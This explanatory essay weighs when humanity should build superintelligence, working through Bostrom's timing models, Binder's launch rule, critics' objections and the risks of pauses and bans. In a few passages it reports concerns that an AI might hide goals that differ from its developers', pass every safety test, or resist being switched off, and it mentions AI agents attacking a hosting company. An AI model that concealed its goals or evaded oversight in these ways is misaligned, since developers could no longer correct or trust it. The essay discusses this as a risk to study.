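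A reader who rebuilt the basic model found one wrong figure in Bostrom's results. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 31.4 years, not 14.3. The formula above also gives 31.4 years.

The results in the second column vary most with the assumptions. With a 50% risk and slow safety progress, the best wait ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on how much people care about the distant future and how good they expect it to be. When safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, changing those same assumptions shifts the best wait by less than five years. All of these figures use the 2.5% death rate, and a more realistic rate would tend to lengthen the waits.

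### A short pause at the end

The calculations so far assume that risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks safety research would go much faster once developers had a system capable of superintelligence, because they could test it and use it to help with the research. In his model, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the capability exists, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that.

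The first two stages together would remove nearly half the risk in 1.3 years. Under these assumptions, a developer who could launch today at a 20% or 50% risk should usually wait 1.3 years. At 80%, the best wait is 6.3 years. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause before using it fully.

He gives no evidence for those rates of progress, yet they almost directly determine his answers. Waits of 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years recur in his results because he assumed progress would slow at those points. The recommended pause would be longer if the fast stage lasted five years, and the best time to stop would be earlier if studying the finished system were dangerous, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

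The argument about when to pause is more useful than the specific dates. If a year of safety research achieves more when researchers have the real system, a pause just before launch removes more risk than an earlier pause of the same length, with the same number of lives lost. This favours pausing at expert-level AI, as in Plan A, over pausing well below that level. In some of Bostrom's cases, existing people would do best if companies reached the capability years sooner than they otherwise would, then paused.

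A real pause also has risks that the timing model leaves out. Development might move to secret military projects, or chips might keep improving so that progress is abrupt when the ban ends. Bostrom also fears that a temporary ban would become permanent. By his figures, a 5% chance of a permanent ban is nearly as bad for existing people as 5 extra percentage points of catastrophe risk, since under a permanent ban they would have 40 years left instead of 1,400.

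### If rejuvenation comes late, or never

Bostrom's basic model assumes that death rates fall on the day superintelligence is successfully launched. On the central estimate, a superintelligence launched in 2030 would take 21 years, until about 2051, to develop rejuvenation. At Bostrom's death rate, 40% of existing people would die before then, and the survivors' gains would bring the average remaining life for the whole group to about 850 years.

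This lag hardly changes the break-even rule if a year's pause still delays the treatment by a full year. At a 20% risk, the required fall in risk stays at 1.9 percentage points. But human researchers would keep working during a pause, so a year's pause would delay rejuvenation by only about 0.72 years. That lowers the required fall to about 1.4 points at Bostrom's death rate.

The value of never launching changes much more. In the central case, humans would develop rejuvenation by themselves in 2075. If that eventually led to the same 1,400-year lives, people alive in 2030 could expect to live about 480 more years on average without superintelligence, again assuming Bostrom's death rate. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching would then fall from 97% to 43%.

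The next table applies this to the three standard pauses and shows how high the catastrophe risk at the later launch could be with the pause still benefiting people alive in 2030. The calculation is rough. It uses present death rates at each age instead of the constant 2.5%, assumes the pauses delay rejuvenation by 1.4, 7.2 and 24.3 years, and counts only length of life.

| Risk if launched in 2030 | After a 2-year pause | After a 10-year pause | After a 50-year pause |
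|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | About 0% | No risk is low enough |
| 20% | 18.5% | 11% | No risk is low enough |
| 50% | 49% | 45% | 22% |

A 2-year pause would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk very little. A 10-year pause would have to cut a 20% risk nearly in half, which seems possible if alignment researchers use the time well, but if the starting risk were 10%, the benefits could only just match the harm from delay. Most people who are now middle-aged would die before a 50-year pause ended, so it would leave existing people worse off overall unless the starting risk were above roughly 37%.

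These results would change greatly if rejuvenation were impossible or added little. With a gain of 20 years, a 20% risk would have to fall by only 0.3 percentage points a year to justify waiting under Bostrom's rule. With no gain in lifespan or quality of life, the required fall is negative. Waiting is then better even without any safety progress, because superintelligence would expose existing people to a risk of death without benefiting them.

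Bostrom considers a related case, in which ordinary medicine or weaker AI lowers death rates before superintelligence arrives. If death rates fell to the 1-in-1,400 level as soon as the capability existed, the best pause at a 50% risk of catastrophe would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5%. Even the prospect of such medicine would be a reason to wait, since people could expect to survive the pause. One reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely this case is. The objection is fair, because the best length for a pause depends on that likelihood as much as on the risk of catastrophe.

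### If the main benefit is wealth

Even if superintelligence didn't lengthen lives, it might still make people very rich. In 2024, the economist Charles Jones published a model of how much extinction risk economic growth from AI would justify. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. The best duration depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer.

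Suppose an AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption, another year of AI gains them 10% of a year's consumption, with an expected loss of 1% of six times that consumption, or 6%. They should therefore keep the AI running. But as they get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption. Once a year of life is worth more than ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss exceeds the gain and they should switch the AI off.

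If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of happiness, a common assumption, the switch-off point comes after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have run a 33% risk of extinction. If each doubling adds less happiness than the last, the point comes after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run a risk of about 4%. Economists disagree about which assumption is closer to the truth, so we can't get a clear answer from growth alone.

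Jones found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. His model therefore leads to the same main conclusion as Bostrom's, that the case for taking large risks depends on medicine rather than wealth.

### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström calls the general direction of Bostrom's paper abhorrent. He complains that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people that the far future matters. The paper states this limit and leaves for later the impersonal view, which also counts the good lives of people who may or may not come to exist. Häggström thinks this doesn't excuse the omission, because policymakers may read the half that has appeared. Replying to similar complaints under *Optimal Timing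 for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he does not endorse the paper's person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more plausible mixture and thinks it helps to study the parts separately.

Even existing people care about more than their own years of life. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that they want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. His answer covers living relatives but not the wish that humanity should continue, which he agreed would need a separate analysis.

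His readers disagreed about how much that wish matters, which is a question of fact. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, argued that almost any politician would call the end of humanity a disaster even if everyone now alive lived happily to the end. Another reader replied that people save little for distant descendants and have fewer and fewer children, and cited a survey in which participants did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad.

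Even a small concern for humanity's survival would change the result. One reader recalculated Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Average remaining life fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell to about 6%. People who expect to live for a thousand years can more easily give up some of that time, so this is a serious weakness in any argument for haste that rests on self-interest alone.

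Several readers thought Bostrom was too optimistic about the medicine. Billionaires might keep it for themselves, leaving the average person with almost nothing. The model also treats death as the worst outcome, but a superintelligence that obeyed a few powerful people might leave everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse. Others asked why Bostrom had ignored cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a reason to launch later, but doubted that many people would choose to be frozen.

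Häggström's last objection is that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk, and he notes that the paper never mentions consent. He expects that most ordinary people would think an offer of a thousand years of life absurd if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. Kulveit made a similar point about the surgery comparison, since a surgeon needs the patient's permission. Bostrom replied that patients also need to know the odds before they decide, and that one can work out the odds without settling who should choose.

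That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on the result. Permission would be hard to get because, by the same calculation, an 86-year-old and a 30-year-old who agree on every fact about the risk could still rationally want launch dates many years apart.

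## Should humanity reach superintelligence eventually, and how long could it wait?

The best waits in Bostrom's 2026 model are short because people alive today grow old and die while they wait. Humanity as a whole can wait much longer. On the impersonal view, which also counts possible future people, a delay of decades does very little harm if it makes a good outcome even slightly more likely. For a 20% catastrophe risk that falls by a tenth each year, a timing rule that Damon Binder published in 2021 gives a best wait of about 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's basic model.

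A ten-year pause on superintelligence would mean some years without better medicine, but a permanent ban would forfeit everything that only a superintelligence could provide. Few of the best-known supporters of a pause want a permanent ban. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, although their treaty has no end date. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", but that people can enjoy the abundance only if they avoid the risks.

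### Reasons to get there eventually

Some problems may be too hard for humans to solve alone. If rejuvenating old bodies and building a molecular factory are among them, a permanent ban on superintelligence would mean we never do either.

A superintelligence could also protect humanity from other dangers. Bostrom suggests that it could help governments avoid wars, counter new biological weapons and predict the results of decisions that affect the whole world. This protection matters more over longer periods, because small yearly risks add up. If humanity had a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, it would have a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 years, but only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000. Over such periods, even a very risky launch would be better than none if success permanently removed the other risks.

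The 0.1% annual figure is close to a published estimate. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares AI with other threats, using figures from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

| Danger | Chance of existential catastrophe in a century |
|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1 in 1,000,000 |
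| All natural dangers together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| AI with the wrong goals | 1 in 10 |

The three dangers listed just before AI add up to about 8% a century, or 0.08% a year. Nature, nuclear war and environmental damage together come to about 0.003% a year. These figures are one philosopher's judgements, but if they are roughly right, engineered diseases are some reason to hurry but asteroids are not.

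In 2023, Scott Alexander put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI, humanity had more than a 50% chance of being dead or in steep decline within a century. He considered synthetic biology the most likely cause. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is far lower, and a society in decline, unlike an extinct one, could still recover.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

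The possible size of the future is a reason to reach superintelligence and also a reason to be patient about it. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of about 10¹³ stars that includes the Milky Way. With molecular nanotechnology, a civilisation might use the energy of each star to run 10⁴² computer operations a second. Simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second or fewer, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated people, or 10³⁸ across the supercluster. If each lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ possible lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. Even with no simulated people and only ten billion humans around each star, the loss is over ten trillion possible lives a second.

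This looks like an argument for extreme haste, but Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose the good future would last T years, all equally valuable, and humanity has a chance p of reaching it. The expected value is p × T. A delay of D years that raises the chance by one percentage point changes this to (p + 0.01) × (T − D), which is an improvement as long as:

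D < 0.01 × T / (p + 0.01)

If T is a billion years and p is 80%, D can be as long as 12 million years. Bostrom estimates D at over 10 million years. By the same calculation, a 10-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about a millionth of a percentage point.

That last figure is a poor basis for planning. It depends on giving a person born in a billion years as much weight as one born today, and nobody can tell whether a treaty lowers or raises the risk by a millionth of a point. The argument is far more convincing for a pause that could plausibly cut the risk by several points.

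Bostrom also made an exception in 2003 for anyone who takes the person-affecting view and cares only about existing people. Those people can benefit only if advanced technology arrives before they die, so someone with this view has to weigh the risk that they die of old age against the risk of catastrophe, and should put more emphasis on speed. Bostrom works out this exception in detail in his 2026 paper.

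The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *High risk, low reward* that the more dangerous the world is, the less it helps to reduce the danger slightly. If humanity has a 20% chance of dying out each century, it can expect to last about four more centuries. Lowering this century's risk to 19% adds five years to that, not ten million. If the risk were 2% every century, lowering this century's to 1% would add 50 years.

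The astronomical figures therefore hold only if today's dangers are temporary. Bostrom describes a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which the dangers pass because richer societies spend more on safety, so faster growth improves humanity's long-run chances even if it adds to the risk at first. Thorstad doubts such arguments because he thinks new technology probably causes the worst risks, regardless of how much people consume, and real societies may spend less on safety than they should. A trustworthy superintelligence is one of the few things that could plausibly make the risk very low and keep it there. The hope of a vast future may therefore depend on building one eventually, as well as on waiting until it is safe.

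### The case for never

*Astronomical Waste* does not support a permanent ban. Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential as an existential risk, and a ban that kept people on Earth forever might qualify. Supporters of a permanent ban have to argue that the risk from superintelligence can never fall far enough to justify building it, or that humans could do well without it.

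Their main worry is control. People run the world largely because they are the most intelligent species in it, and a superintelligence would end human control even if it treated people kindly. A government can lift a ban it regrets, but nobody could count on being able to switch off a superintelligence that resisted.

An obedient superintelligence would be dangerous too. In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo points out that an American president could hardly use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, but might be able to do so with a superintelligence. Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that the amount of power such a system confers matters more than whether anyone controls it. A doomsday cult could do enormous damage with a perfectly obedient one.

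The other part of the case is that human scientists with narrow AI could provide most of what people want from superintelligence. In the central estimates, they would finish fusion, ten-gene editing, rejuvenation and human brain emulation by 2100. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, and someone who trusts the estimated dates has little reason to accept that risk.

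This is a good argument for waiting a long time, but a weaker one for waiting forever. Rejuvenation and emulation may be beyond human researchers, and the dates given for them are little better than guesses. The other risks to humanity would continue throughout the ban. Each generation would also have to renew the ban, with better computers and more knowledge than the one before. The treaties against spreading nuclear weapons and making biological ones date from around 1970, so there is only about half a century of evidence on how long such restraint can last. During that time, the Soviet Union secretly violated the biological weapons treaty for years.

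### Binder's rule for when to launch

Binder's model, which Bostrom summarises in a footnote, weighs the risk of launching against the risk of waiting. Humanity faces a constant chance of extinction, b, every year until it launches a superintelligence. The launch then either succeeds and ends all risk, or kills everyone. If P is the catastrophe risk after t years of waiting, the chance of surviving the wait and then succeeding is:

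e^(−b × t) × (1 − P)

The first part shrinks by a proportion b each year. The second part grows as safety research lowers P. Waiting another year helps as long as the chance of a successful launch, 1 − P, grows by a larger proportion than b:

(yearly fall in P) / (1 − P) > b

If P, the chance of failure, falls from 20% to 18% during a year's wait, the chance of success rises from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%. That is 25 times a background risk of 0.1% for the year, so the wait is well worth it.

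Let P be the chance that launching superintelligence destroys humanity, and b the chance each year that something else does. If safety research removes a constant fraction r of P each year, the best time to launch is when P has fallen to b/(b + r), which is just under 1% when r is 10% and b is 0.1%. If P starts at 20%, this takes 29 years. The chance that something else destroys humanity during the wait is about 3%, and the overall chance of success is 96%, compared with 80% for an immediate launch.

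The table gives the best wait for other values, starting from a 20% risk.

| Background risk per year | Safety work removes a tenth of the risk a year | Safety work removes a hundredth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 62 years | 419 years |
| 0.1% | 29 years | 79 years |
| 1% | 8 years | Launch now |

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* assumes a higher starting risk and steadier progress. Its guesses are that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. If research continued at that rate, under Binder's rule it would be best to wait the full fifty years until the risk reached zero, even with a background risk of 0.1% a year. If progress slowed as researchers solved the easier problems, the best wait would probably be shorter.

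The rule gives no value to anything that happens before the launch, which can lead to odd results. If the catastrophe risk were stuck at 95%, the rule would favour launching at once, since humanity would otherwise die out eventually. It would favour this even if waiting gave humanity a thousand good years before extinction.

Governments might also use a different value of b from the one that suits humanity. A government that saw a 1% chance each year of losing a major war might use 1% as its value of b and launch despite a catastrophe risk of almost 9%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% could then do harm by persuading that government to launch when everyone else would be better off waiting.

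### Why a decade, and why no end date

The rule is useful only if we know how quickly safety research lowers the risk. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why developers could not simply learn from each such incident and fix the problem.

He answered that the worst failures might stay hidden. An AI that knew its goals differed from its developers' could conceal this until it no longer needed to, so the developers wouldn't know there was anything to fix until it was too late. Developers will also probably change their basic methods several times on the way to superintelligence. If they sometimes have to start again with a different design, the lost months add up. Safe methods may also take longer. Kokotajlo compares them to seat belts and airbags, which make a car more expensive.

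These reasons suggest the work would take years, but not specifically ten. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could finish in a decade alone. His schedule depends on first building trustworthy human-level AI. A billion copies, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might then solve the remaining problems in a few years. Thomas Larsen, who helped write the plan, told Axios that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

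Yudkowsky and Soares would not trust AI helpers, and they expect that a launch with present methods would almost certainly fail. They want the ban to last until somebody understands the problem, and nobody can say when that will be.

Binder's rule helps explain why such pessimism favours a long wait. If a launch has only a 5% chance of success and research adds half a percentage point a year, the chance grows by a tenth in one year. That proportional gain is 100 times a background risk of 0.1%. If the chance of success is already 80%, the same half point is a proportional gain of only 0.6%. But an open-ended ban becomes permanent if nothing improves while it lasts, and Yudkowsky and Soares hope that more intelligent people will bring about the improvement.

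### Safety research on old models

Under a strict treaty, safety researchers would have only existing models to study. Bostrom argues that nobody will know exactly which algorithms superintelligence will use until developers can build it, so researchers can't test their methods on the actual system before then. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* adds that experiments on the wrong kind of system may be irrelevant. A fifty-year ban might therefore produce far less useful safety work than its length suggests.

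Supporters of a strict ban can reply that researchers still have plenty to study. Nobody fully understands how today's models work, and a safety method that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on a superintelligence. Some theoretical work needs no new models. This reply is fair for the first few years, but it becomes less convincing with each decade that researchers spend on the same systems.

When safety research progresses slowly, the optimal wait is longer and brings less benefit. In the table, if risk falls by a hundredth each year instead of a tenth, the optimal wait grows from 29 years to 79. The overall chance of success is then only 84%, compared with 80% for launching immediately, and nearly everyone alive today would have died before the launch. A very long ban is therefore hard to justify unless safety research can progress reasonably fast without stronger AI.

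Pausing at expert-level AI, as in Plan A, would give researchers better systems to study. They could also use test results to decide when to end the pause. In one version of Bostrom's model, developers test the system repeatedly, launching sooner if it passes and later if it fails. This works slightly better than fixing the date in advance. However, an AI that hides its goals, as Kokotajlo fears, might pass every test.

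### Cheaper chips and a sudden leap

A pause that stops AI training but not chipmaking could make the eventual launch more dangerous. If chips gave twice as much computation per dollar every two years, the same budget would buy 32 times as much after ten years and 33 million times as much after fifty. When the pause ended, developers could immediately use all that extra computing power, known as a hardware overhang, and AI might improve much more abruptly than if nobody had paused. Kokotajlo thinks that if his deal broke down, companies might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when it began.

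Cheaper chips would also let more people try to build superintelligence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* warns that small teams may be unable to afford safety researchers and are harder for regulators to notice. In the extreme case Bostrom describes, superintelligence could run on consumer hardware, and no government could prevent someone from building it.

Yudkowsky and Soares would restrict chip research partly for this reason. Kokotajlo instead wants governments to destroy the data centres built since the deal began if it collapses, so that any new race starts from roughly the same place as before. That would be hard to carry out, because each side would have to give up extremely valuable property just when it most feared the other. It would probably do so only if its rival could destroy the buildings anyway. Even then, researchers would remember any better algorithms they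 had found in the meantime.

A more drastic option is to dismantle the most advanced chip factories. That would remove most of the overhang, but it would give a bigger advantage to any country that had secretly kept 100,000 of the old chips.

### A ban that collapses, or never ends

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Each country would have a reason to continue in secret while the others stopped. If the pause exempted national security, AI research would move to the armed forces, where the public could see less of it. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to support another later. Strict enforcement could push governments towards totalitarian control.

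The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. A leading company that slows down alone can wait only until a rival catches up, so its pause would probably end within months. A national moratorium can last longer. A tightly enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue in any country.

A global ban could become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. Officials could decide each year that one more year of research was worthwhile, especially if they were young and healthy enough to expect to survive the wait.

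Even a small chance that a long pause becomes permanent could cancel much of its benefit. Suppose a 50-year treaty lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5%, but has a 10% chance of never ending. If a permanent ban counts as a total loss, the treaty raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, instead of 95%. On that assumption, the treaty does more harm than good if its chance of never ending is above about 16%. But counting a permanent ban as a total loss is too harsh, because people would go on living good lives under it and might still settle other planets without a superintelligence. The ban would also be unlikely to last forever, since no human institution ever has.

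Supporters of a ban reply that most of Bostrom's list describes a badly designed pause or a failure to get one, and that neither is a reason to race ahead. They add that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a world police state, and that large data centres are no harder to control. They expect the ban to be temporary, with governments lifting it once there is broad agreement that superintelligence is safe or that the risk is worth taking.

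The reply about enforcement is persuasive as long as dangerous training needs a large data centre. If ordinary computers became powerful enough for such training, inspectors would have to search homes and offices, and the comparison with nuclear material would no longer hold. The reply about lifting the ban is less convincing, because governments may never reach broad agreement.

### Other dangers during the wait

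During a long pause, people could invent other dangerous technologies with no superintelligence to protect them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* presents this as the strongest argument for hurrying. If superintelligence came first and worked as intended, humanity would face one great danger instead of several. But hurrying leaves less time to make superintelligence safe, which could cancel or outweigh the benefit.

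A pause that permits powerful AI could raise the background risk. Bostrom warns that AI just short of superintelligence might help people make deadlier biological weapons or huge swarms of drones, and a pause at that level would keep the world exposed to these risks for years. If the background risk rose from 0.1% to 1% a year, the best wait in Binder's model would fall from 29 years to 8. A strict treaty would avoid some of this danger, but it would deprive doctors of better tools for detecting new diseases and designing vaccines.

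Critics of hurrying doubt that a more powerful AI would provide protection when nobody knows how to control it. They are right that an uncontrolled superintelligence would offer none. The risk figures also favor a short pause, because even at 1% a year, the background risk takes 22 years to add up to the 20% risk of launching now.

### When delay is a benefit

Delay may be better for technologies that people could use as weapons. Nielsen fears "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but some people would use one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, looked for weapons that could kill nearly everyone. Scientists have accidentally made mousepox far deadlier, which raised fears that someone could do the same to smallpox.

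Nielsen thinks scientists will probably discover such recipes one day if research continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would greatly speed up their discovery. He takes seriously the possibility that tiny machines could copy themselves out of control, since microbes once multiplied until they changed the whole atmosphere. The only defence against some recipes may be to avoid the research that leads to them.

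If Drexler is right, molecular factories could multiply very quickly, and they could presumably make weapons as easily as anything else. Some of the 36-year delay under a 50-year pause might therefore be welcome.

Whether the factory is welcome depends partly on whether superintelligence arrives first. In the central case, a superintelligence launched in 2030 would build the factory around 2046 and could help guard against its misuse. After a 50-year pause, superintelligence would arrive in 2080, six years before humans would have finished the factory alone. In the early case, the pause would delay the factory by about 19 years, but humans would finish it in 2056 and have to manage it for 24 years without a superintelligence that might protect them.

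Even then, the pause could be the safer choice. Suppose the factory has a 5% chance of destroying humanity if people manage it alone and a 1% chance if a trustworthy superintelligence helps. If launching superintelligence in 2030 carries a 20% risk, humanity's chance of surviving both technologies is 0.80 × 0.99, or 79%. If a 50-year pause lowers the AI risk to 5% and humans build the factory first, the chance is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90%. The pause would be worse only if the factory's risk without superintelligence were above about 17%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that a dangerous factory is a reason to hurry only if it is nearly as dangerous as launching superintelligence early.

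Governments could also delay the factory. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends delaying dangerous technologies together with AI while speeding up protective ones, which Bostrom called differential technological development. For example, governments could postpone self-copying machines and spend more on vaccines. This would require extensive international cooperation, but there would be few groups to supervise at first, since only one company has published results on placing carbon atoms this way.

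Separating the useful from the harmful is harder in biology, because the knowledge that helps scientists design a virus to carry a gene therapy could also help someone design a deadlier virus. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Slowing all advanced biology would delay rejuvenation, and that delay accounts for most of the deaths a pause might cause. Narrower rules, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, would cause far less delay. Fusion plants and treatments that edit one liver gene pose little danger of this kind, so delaying them would postpone their benefits with little gain in safety.
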